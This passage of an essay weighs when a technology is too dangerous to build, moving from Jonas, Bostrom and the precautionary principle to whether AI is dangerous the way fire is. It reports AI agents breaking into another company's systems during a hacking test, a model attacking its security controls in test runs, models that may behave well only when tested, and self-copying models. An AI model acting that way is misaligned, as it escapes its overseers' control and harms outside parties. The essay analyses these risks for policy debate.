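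Harms spread across many people are hard to trace to one company, even when they are physical. Many of the daughters whose mothers took DES couldn't find out which company had made the pills. Page reports that some courts relaxed the usual rules of proof to help them, while others rejected their claims. A child who breathed lead beside a busy road would have had even more trouble naming the refinery that supplied the petrol.

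Compensation also depends on the manufacturer having enough money, and a company can do far more harm than it can pay for. Page cites an estimate that nine million American workers were exposed to asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. In August 1982 the Manville Corporation, the largest asbestos producer in the Western world, filed for bankruptcy and gave the projected cost of the lawsuits as its main reason.

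## The view that enough danger makes a technology wrong to build

Some philosophers think that once a technology is dangerous enough, it is wrong to build or release it, however large its expected benefits and however good its makers' aims. In their view, people must prevent certain harms, rather than put a price on them or pay for them afterwards, because no court could compensate anyone for a disaster that killed everybody. By contrast, a court can make a bankrupt asbestos company pay its victims something.

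Someone who weighs harms against benefits can also oppose a very dangerous technology, but she has to change her mind if the benefits grow large enough. Someone who thinks building a technology is wrong past a certain level of danger can keep opposing it however large the benefits are. She condemns the act of building, even though the technology itself might work perfectly, have a decent purpose and probably do a great deal of good.

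### Jonas on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that modern technology had changed the nature of people's moral obligations. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he set out what people owe to future generations and the environment in an age of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. He based these duties on metaphysics, not religion.

Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Jonas adapted this, telling them to keep the effects of their actions "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", as quoted in transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023). According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he also held a stricter rule, that nobody may ever make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action".

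Hans Jonas's rule against gambling with the existence or "essence" of humanity concerns what people stake, not how likely they are to lose it. Similarly, a father may bet his watch on a horse but not his children's home, even at good odds. Taken literally, the rule forbids taking even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. Because it covers "essence", it also applies to technologies that would leave everyone alive but change human nature, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "dangerous".

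Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", which *Heurystyka strachu* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains as the idea that people recognize what matters when they see that it is at stake. For example, a village may never discuss its river until a factory owner wants to dump waste in it. Fear may well help people find out what is worth protecting, but it is less reliable for estimating danger, since many people fear nuclear reactors more than coal.

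### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck rather than careful policy.

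Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. Any science student could have destroyed a city, and a few people would have done so out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. The physicists who made this possible might only have wanted to understand the atom.

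Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

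Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the society that develops it. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be much less of a threat if the police could stop every would-be bomber in time. The urn metaphor is more useful for deciding when to release a technology than for judging whether it is bad.

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, he advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers. The technique might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, but it could also make bomb material easier to produce.

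### Acting before there is proof

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. In its weak form, it allows governments to act against a serious threat that scientists haven't yet proved. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In its strong form, the principle keeps a technology off the market until its makers show that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes close to this strong form, stating that risky activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand the harm those activities might do.

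There are good reasons to accept the weak form. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. At that point he would say he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because he needs to be surer when a mistake would kill him.

A serious harm can also escape detection, so a regulator who insisted on proof might never get it. Hansson writes that, as a rule of thumb, studies of human populations can reliably detect a rise in a disease only if the rise is about 10% or more. Suppose 10 in every 100 people in a city of a million would die of heart disease anyway. A chemical that raised this to 11 would cause 10,000 extra deaths, and the increase might go unnoticed.

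The weak form of the precautionary principle permits precautions but doesn't make any technology wrong to build. The strong form can, but it requires evidence of safety that makers often can't provide. Thomas Midgley couldn't have shown in 1930 that CFCs were harmless to the ozone layer. A regulator applying the strong form would have kept CFCs out of kitchens, which looks wise in retrospect, but would also have had to ban the poisonous gases they replaced.

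### Risking other people's lives

Sometimes people object less to the size of a danger than to who bears it. Hansson describes a gas leak in a factory. If the manager sends in the only available repairman, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected death toll is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so a manager who only counted deaths would send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending him would be unfair and violate his rights. Many people would hesitate too, though the neighbours also have rights, and it would matter whether the repairman volunteered.

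Hansson rejects simply comparing total gains with total losses, and he also rejects giving each person a veto over any risk that doesn't benefit her. He proposes judging the whole system of risks instead. A woman may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, but benefit from another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Such a system could still give one class nearly all the dangerous jobs and leave its members only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore argues that a person should face a risk only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

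This rule can make it wrong to release a technology that easily passes a cost-benefit test. But it doesn't set a limit on danger, because it can forbid a small risk to people who get nothing in return and allow a large one that everybody shares and benefits from. It supports such a limit only if some dangers are too great for any system to distribute fairly.

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom accepts that this would amount to a blanket ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote is more practical, but it would let five billion people risk the lives of three billion who refused, and future generations couldn't vote at all.

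### A good technology at the wrong time

The choice is often between building something now and building it later. In the following invented example, a city plans a road tunnel under a river. Let the benefit be 1 if the tunnel holds and the loss be 5 if it floods. If the city builds now, there is a 10% chance of a flood, so the expected value is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

The city could instead spend two years studying the rock. The delay would cost a tenth of the benefit, leaving 0.9, but would reduce the risk to 2%. The expected value would then be

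0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.882 − 0.1 = 0.782

The tunnel is good in expectation even if the city builds it now, with an expected value of 0.4. Building it now is still wrong, because waiting is worth almost twice as much and exposes people to a fifth of the risk. A mayor who opposes the tunnel this year can consistently support it in two years.

| | Benefit if the tunnel holds | Chance of a flood | Expected value |
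|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Wait, at a small cost | 0.9 | 2% | 0.782 |
| Wait, at a large cost | 0.4 | 2% | 0.292 |
| Wait, but learn nothing useful | 0.9 | 10% | 0.31 |

The last two rows reverse the result. The city should build now if delay would lose more than about 49% of the benefit, perhaps because the tunnel leads to the only hospital, or if the study leaves the risk at 10%. When waiting loses a tenth of the benefit, it is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 8.5%.

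All of this is ordinary weighing, but a defender of a threshold goes further. If she sets the limit at a 5% chance of a flood and no study can get the risk below 10%, she will oppose the tunnel indefinitely, even though building it is worth 0.4 and the city has no better option.

Bostrom discusses a much more serious case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

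The calculations can be wrong. Before an American test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it wouldn't contribute. If the limit is 5%, an estimate of 2% is reassuring only if the people who made it are unlikely to have missed something.

Bostrom has since written a much less cautious paper about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die of something and superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it. Launching it increases their life expectancy if

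(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds as long as *p* is below about 97%. When he allows for waiting, the longest delays pay off when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die in the meantime and gain little.

The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, and nobody has shown that level of risk to be acceptable. It leaves out future generations, and in a note above an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasizes that other important factors affect the best timing. The figure also depends on how much life people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk for people with 40 years left would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 22% for a child with 70 years left and 71% for someone with 8 years left,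 so a gamble that suits an old person may be terrible for a child.

### "Probably good" and "too risky"

In an online discussion in 2023, several people said that AI would probably be good but that its risks were still unacceptable. One thought it might well be the best technology ever, and expected it to bring great wealth and perhaps cure ageing, but considered the risk of an existential catastrophe far too high. Another argued that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be too much even with a 90% chance of a wonderful future, given the stakes and the difficulty of reversing course. A third put the chance of a good outcome above 80%, and thought most of the bad outcomes would fall far short of extinction.

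A person can consistently call a technology both "probably good" and "too risky", because the most likely outcome can be good while the worst is bad enough to outweigh it. For example, a technology with a 90% chance of a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of a loss of 20 will probably turn out well, but its expected value is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1.

People can also call a risk unacceptable because they think waiting would reduce it, as with the tunnel, or because they would refuse a 10% chance of extinction whatever the benefits. Their reason affects what would change their minds. Someone worried about the expected loss should accept the technology if its benefits grow enough, and someone who wants to wait should accept it once waiting would no longer reduce the risk. Someone who refuses a 10% chance of extinction whatever the benefits will accept the technology only when the risk falls.

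Another participant compared AI to a bone-marrow transplant that kills 66% of patients but is the only hope for people who will certainly die without it. This resembles Bostrom's surgery and has the same weakness, since the fact that every person alive will die doesn't mean that humanity will. Jonas would object to the gamble because it stakes humanity, while Bostrom's model counts only the years that existing people gain or lose. They disagree about what to count, and no estimate of the risk can settle that.

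### Precaution can forbid the precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. A regulator who rejects a new vaccine because it might cause serious harm lets a disease spread, which might also cause serious harm.

A rule against risking humanity's future would seem to forbid both adopting Bostrom's remedy for black balls and doing without it. He argues that governments might have to watch everybody constantly to prevent attacks with something like easy nuclear weapons, and he imagines citizens wearing cameras and microphones around their necks. He admits that such surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also warns that a world government might adopt a harmful ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

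Defenders can limit the rule to dangers that are catastrophic and irreversible. The narrower rule often gives a clear answer. For example, giving up laser enrichment might make electricity slightly more expensive, but that wouldn't be catastrophic. If either choice could be catastrophic, though, people have to compare probabilities, much as they would when weighing harms.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

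Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing *existential risk* (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies that at least 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten million billion, lives are at stake. On that figure, a new toaster with a one in 10 billion chance of ending humanity would cause an expected loss of a million lives, which would outweigh any benefit of the toaster. But banning the toaster might carry a similar risk, and nobody could tell which risk was greater. Haggstrom worries a great deal about extinction, but he is "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking such figures literally.

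Jonas's rule has the same trouble with the toaster, because it allows no risk to humanity at all. A threshold above zero avoids this problem by letting people ignore very small chances. Hansson offers some support for not always multiplying probability by harm. Expected values predict road deaths well because luck averages out over many accidents, but luck can't average out over a single event that ends everything.

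Small risks can add up. If people released 1,000 technologies, each with an independent 0.1% chance of destroying civilization, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. A defender of this view therefore also needs a limit on total risk and a way to divide the allowed risk among inventors who may never have met.

### When only one builder abstains

Suppose a careful company can release a technology with a 10% risk, and a careless rival will release it with a 20% risk if the careful company holds back. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 5, as for the tunnel, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if the careful company releases it and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if the rival does. Someone who weighs outcomes will tell the careful company to go ahead. A defender of a threshold can answer that gambling with other people's lives is wrong even to prevent a worse gamble, but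 this is hard to accept when the same people would die either way.

But the careful company's argument is easy to abuse because both rivals can believe they are the careful one. Bostrom notes that many scientists justified building the atomic bomb by the danger that Nazi Germany might get it first, but kept working on it after Germany's defeat. When people say that somebody else will build a technology if they don't, he replies that their work usually makes it arrive at least a little sooner, and that even a month could matter if each month without a defence is dangerous. If their work didn't affect the timing, it would be a waste of effort.

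But Bostrom accepts that one party's caution achieves little when others have strong reasons to go ahead. The more people who can release something, the more likely it is that one of them will. If each of 20 laboratories has an independent 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. An effective limit therefore needs an agreement that binds nearly everyone. Governments reached such an agreement on CFCs, though by then food could be refrigerated without them.

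### Where to draw the line

Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Hansson takes up the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people who believe in rights usually think stealing even a penny violates them, so they have no principle for deciding which probabilities of harm are too small to matter. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that drawing the line without considering the benefits is implausible. A risk that people would accept from a device that deflects asteroids might be outrageous from a new perfume. But if the threshold depends on the benefits, the view becomes hard to distinguish from weighing risks against benefits.

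The proposed limits also differ enormously. Hansson reports that the most common suggestions for a risk of death too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by contrast, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. Both could be reasonable, because the limits Hansson reports mark risks small enough to ignore, while the model is meant to find the largest gamble worth taking. But the threshold could lie almost anywhere in the wide gap between them.

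Defenders can reply that a line may be somewhat arbitrary without being pointless. No principle shows that the speed limit outside a school should be 30 kilometres an hour and not 32, but drivers who go at 90 are clearly doing wrong. This is a fair reply about extreme cases, but it helps less with deciding how much danger is too much, because a town can lower its speed limit after a few accidents, while a civilization might not survive its first accident with a dangerous technology.

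## Whether AI is dangerous in the way fire is

Someone who weighs harms against benefits and someone who sets a limit on danger can both accept AI if its worst accident would be no worse than a fire that destroys a street. They are more likely to disagree if nobody could recover from the worst accident. Saying that only the uses of a technology can be bad doesn't help much if an AI system can do harm that no user intended. A court that asks for a safer design needs to know whether engineers can build one. So people reach different verdicts on AI mostly because they picture different kinds of danger, and some of them picture a danger like that of fire.

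### The argument from fire and electricity

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compares AI to fire in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He recalls Prometheus, whom the Greek gods punished for giving fire to humans. Andreessen supposes such myths exist to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, and he grants that fire can burn down whole cities. But fire also kept people warm and safe, and he thinks the myth leaves out this much larger benefit. He calls AI quite possibly the best thing civilization has ever created.

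Others in the industry compare AI to electricity instead. Mint's *Quote of the day by Michael Dell on AI* reports that Dell, who runs Dell Technologies, said in 2026 that AI would transform the world when it left the screen, as electricity did when it left the power plant. He was talking about usefulness, but electricity also kills people, and societies responded with fuses, insulation and wiring rules. Dell wants similar safeguards for AI. Asianet Newsable's *Dell CEO Rejects AI Bubble Fears* reports that he called in October for monitoring, human oversight and limits on what AI agents may do, but opposed halting development.

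The argument behind these comparisons runs roughly as follows:

1. Fire is dangerous and has done enormous good.
2. People learned to live with it, keeping most of the good and preventing much of the harm.
3. AI is also dangerous and could also do enormous good.
4. So people can learn to live with AI.

The conclusion is only that people *can* learn to live with AI, not that they will, and it leaves open how many will die first. People are still learning to live with fire, since smoke from cooking and heating kills millions of them a year. Leaded petrol was dangerous too, and people dealt with it by banning it, so someone who compared AI to leaded petrol instead of fire would draw a gloomier conclusion.

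### Is "technology" too broad a class?

Some critics object that nobody can predict much about AI from the fact that it is a technology. Hearing aids and nerve gas are both technologies, and they have little in common except that people applied knowledge to make them. AI also fits other descriptions, and someone who thinks of it as a weapon or a new kind of mind will expect worse results than someone who thinks of it as the next electricity. People who list the successes of technology also tend to leave out inventions that governments have restricted, such as chemical weapons, and few people feel worse off because of those restrictions.

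Defenders of the broad record reply that it contains many more cases than any narrow class, and that people may choose a narrow class because it supports what they already believe. They presume that a technology will be beneficial unless specific evidence shows otherwise, as a doctor presumes that a headache is harmless until she finds a reason to worry.

Suppose a historian studies 100 inventions and judges 98 of them good on balance. On that record, the next invention has a 98% chance of being good. But suppose the next invention can spread by itself, and only five of the 100 could do that, including both of the bad ones. Three of those five were good, so the chance falls to 60%. Those five are a more relevant comparison, but with so few, one mistake matters more. If the historian misjudged one of them, the right figure would be 40% or 80%. The list also could never include an invention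 that killed everybody, because no historian would be left to record it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the assumption that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence that it won't. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity but to change society gradually, because companies need time to build products, and workers and institutions need time to adapt.

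In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, partly because there is no useful class of similar past events. So they can use history to predict how quickly offices will adopt AI, but not to show that a catastrophe is unlikely. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related criticism that AI could affect society gradually and still be unlike past technologies.

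The central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to step in. This claim is easier to test than a general appeal to history because it depends on how AI systems fail in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

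### Surviving the first large failure

After much of London burned down in 1666, the authorities made people rebuild in brick and stone. An air crash can kill several hundred people, but investigators can study the wreckage, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. After both kinds of disaster, most people are unharmed, the failure has left evidence, and somebody has the power to act on it.

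Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI accidents will be like this. They point out that steamboat, mining and aviation companies all skimped on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety helped cause these failures, though the sample is small. They also admit that social media went differently, because researchers still disagree about which harms its recommendation systems cause. AI companies will learn less from failures that nobody can trace to them.

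During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The failure was easy to trace. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring. It also turned the incident into a new test, in which a model faced very hard tasks and had an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, never attempted one.

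Crash investigators do something similar when they reproduce a fault and check that the repair works. But they don't usually work for the airline, and OpenAI was testing its own product. A model that passes a test based on the last failure may still fail in a new way.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Dublin in October 2026 that such incidents were "early warning shots" from systems that weren't yet very powerful. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports that he thought major incidents could follow within a couple of years if companies and governments didn't do more. On this view, AI has so far been dangerous in the way fire is, but that may change as it becomes more powerful. Fire brigades improved because each generation had more fires to practise on, and no single fire was likely to burn down every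 city.

People can also survive a failure and give up the technology. The airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people, and passenger airships never recovered. According to The News International's *Could global AI race end in ‘Hindenburg-style disaster’?*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge thinks commercial pressure could lead to a similar disaster for AI. Giving up AI would be a mild outcome to someone who fears extinction, but it could be a terrible one to someone who expects AI to cure diseases. Fear of nuclear accidents did this kind of harm when it left people breathing coal smoke.

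### Users, accidents and the system's own choices

People start fires deliberately or by accident, and aircraft crash because of hijackers, tired pilots or cracked metal. AI can also do harm through malicious users and ordinary faults. The dispute is about whether AI is also dangerous because a system can select harmful actions by itself.

An AI agent could do a great deal of damage by selecting actions that lead to a high score, whether or not it wants anything or has values of its own. A chess program selects moves that defeat its opponent in the same way, and it isn't alive. Andreessen writes that people own and control AI, and that it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He is probably right that AI isn't alive, but that doesn't rule out this kind of damage.

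OpenAI now plans for this danger separately. *Path to Astra* lists two ways the model could cause severe harm through hacking. Malicious people might use it, or it might take unauthorized actions although no user intended harm, which is a risk that oven designers don't have to consider.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames the July incident more on the surrounding systems than on the agents' aims. He also objects to accounts that describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing, and would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report. His caution about language is sensible, and better isolation might well have prevented the break-in. But an agent is harder to contain than a flame. A spark gets past a fireguard only by chance, while an agent trying to complete a task can look for gaps, test them one after another and combine several small ones. Engineers therefore have to design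 barriers that withstand a systematic search for weaknesses, even if the agent has no feelings about getting out.

The incident also counts against the claim that harm comes from deployment and not development, because it happened during a test. OpenAI says the danger of unauthorized actions arises during internal development too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent able to reach another company's computers has already been deployed in every way that matters, and that OpenAI responded with the kind of outside controls they recommend. Their claim would then hold, but "deployment" would begin inside the laboratory, before customers or most regulators had seen the product.

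Narayanan and Kapoor had considered this kind of danger, using the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The usual objection is that a capable system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, a problem that doesn't arise with an airliner. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

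"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper's example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled that question, but nobody can settle the chance of a nuclear war by measuring more carefully. The distinction is useful, but astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas researchers may have to build more capable AI systems to find out how such systems behave.

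Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press, which come from people and organizations using AI for their own ends. If they are right, AI may be dangerous in the way smoke from a fire is, because most of the harm would come slowly, in places where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Separating the useful capability from the harmful one

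The heat that cooks dinner can also burn the cook. People can't remove this danger, so they keep fire in stoves and children away from it. Aircraft are easier to make safe, because engineers can make them less likely to crash without making them worse at flying. With nuclear fuel, inspectors can measure how close a country is to a weapon, because most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%.

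Hacking skill is more like heat, since the discovery of a software flaw can be useful both to criminals and to the people who fix it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model it has put at that level. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In one evaluation Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that such models can strengthen defences and also enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale.

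OpenAI therefore tries to separate the users instead of the skills. It planned to give access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people who work on defence, while the model refuses such requests from everyone else. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

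That still leaves 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI also has other programs that look for abuse, and it refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky. It expects these precautions to interrupt some legitimate work.

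Narayanan and Kapoor think that refusals can never be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether a shop will send it to customers or a thief will use it to steal passwords. They would rather rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work against human criminals too.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), offers a precedent. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. This is good evidence that a dangerous skill can make people safer overall. It is less reassuring for a hospital with old software and nobody to repair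 it, because finding a flaw quickly doesn't help if the fix takes a year. The essay names hospitals, schools and power grids among the places at real risk.

### Containing AI once it exists

Aircraft are the easiest of the three to contain. They come from a few factories, need runways, and can't copy themselves. Fire can spread by itself, but it needs fuel, heat and oxygen in one place, and firefighters can put it out by removing any one of them.

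A trained AI model is a set of files that can run on any computer powerful enough, and deleting one copy leaves the others. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits where they can run, but small ones are harder to track. The Straits Times describes a report by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between devices, as computer worms do. Anthropic said such a worm would be hard to get rid of because shutting down one machine wouldn't stop every copy. An oven is largely a way of containing heat, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, complained at the Dublin conference that it has to meet more safety rules than AI does. He wants "safety brakes" that let users stop AI agents.

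In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly but thinks its unpredictable risks justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They reply that such limits won't hold for long. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was possible only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best models.

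Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that governments would need ever stricter controls as AI became cheaper to train. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually removed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was not painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they don't expect the change to AI to be smooth either.

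Someone who favours limits can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If nobody can recall a model after its files spread, the last good chance to prevent harm comes before its release. A gas company can turn off the supply when it discovers a leak, so it can be a little less careful than a company that can't cut off its product.

The two policies also complement each other. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and criminals get an equally good model four months after the first one is released. Releasing the first model to everybody at once would leave the hospitals exposed for 12 months, while giving it only to defenders for the first four months would reduce that to eight. The delay helps only if the hospitals use it to make repairs, and eight months may still be too long.

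### What would change people's minds

Andreessen complains that people who fear AI never say what would prove them wrong. The complaint has some merit, but it also applies to anyone who says AI is just another tool. Each side could look for the following evidence.

| | AI would look more like fire if | AI would look less like fire if |
|---|---|---|
| **Surviving failure** | Serious incidents became rarer as models grew more capable | The same kind of failure recurred on a larger scale after companies said they had fixed it |
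| **The system's own choices** | Agents kept to their instructions when they had no sign that anyone was testing them | Investigators found agents that behaved well only during tests |
| **Separating capabilities** | Defenders repaired flaws faster than attackers used them | Attacks increased even where defenders had the best models |
| **Containment** | Operators could find and remove copies that escaped | Copies kept spreading after a determined effort to delete them |

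The July incident belongs mostly in the right-hand column. It showed that agents can break into the systems of a company that had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites it as one reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. But OpenAI's later tests are some evidence for the left-hand column, and outside investigators could strengthen that evidence by repeating the tests.

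Narayanan and Kapoor say that no new model, whether disappointing or impressive, should change anyone's view of their thesis, because the thesis is about how AI affects society, not how fast it improves. They have also made predictions that could prove wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor discount persuasion experiments in which a person gives up a small bonus to charity, because people often do that willingly. A fair test would require asking for a larger sacrifice, which researchers would find hard to justify.

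Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to build will be harder to persuade with good news. A long run of small, well-handled incidents shows that people can deal with small incidents, which she already believed. She would need a reason to think that enough people and institutions would survive even the worst failure to recover from it, such as evidence that essential services could keep running without any computer an AI system might reach.

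## Whether people keep danger and moral badness apart

Good news about safety may not persuade someone who calls AI dangerous partly because she dislikes it, for example because it copies artists' work without paying them. Psychologists have studied whether people judge danger and badness separately, and have found that each judgement influences the other. People who hear that a technology is risky think less of its benefits, and people who disapprove of an action tend to think it is more dangerous. Most of this research is about older technologies and everyday behaviour. Much of it also measures whether people think a technology is beneficial, which has more to do with whether it is bad on balance than whether it is morally wrong.

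### Things people like seem safer

Roller blading is fun, and it carries a risk of colliding with a car, but you can't judge how fun it is from how risky it is. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) suggests that risk and benefit probably rise together in the real world, because societies tend to ban things that are very risky and do little good. Cigarettes are an obvious exception.

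In people's ratings, risk and benefit usually move in opposite directions. Respondents tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two measures and linked it to people's overall opinion of each activity. People who liked an activity tended to think it was safer and more useful than people who disliked it did.

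Finucane and colleagues explain the pattern by the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by whether it feels good or bad to them. To work out how risky nuclear power is, a person would have to know about accident rates, radiation and waste. She can much more easily answer from how she feels about it. If someone then asks her about its benefits, she can use the same feeling, so her two answers will agree even if she knows very little about reactors.

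But the ratings could follow this pattern even if nobody used the shortcut. Cigarettes really are riskier and less useful than solar panels, so a careful person who rated both would produce an inverse relation without confusing risk with benefit. Differences in what people know could have the same effect. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may know a lot about its smells and leaks, while someone who works there knows what its products are for. Finally, when a researcher asks about the risks of X-rays, people may subtract the benefits and report only the risk that is left.

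### Hurried students

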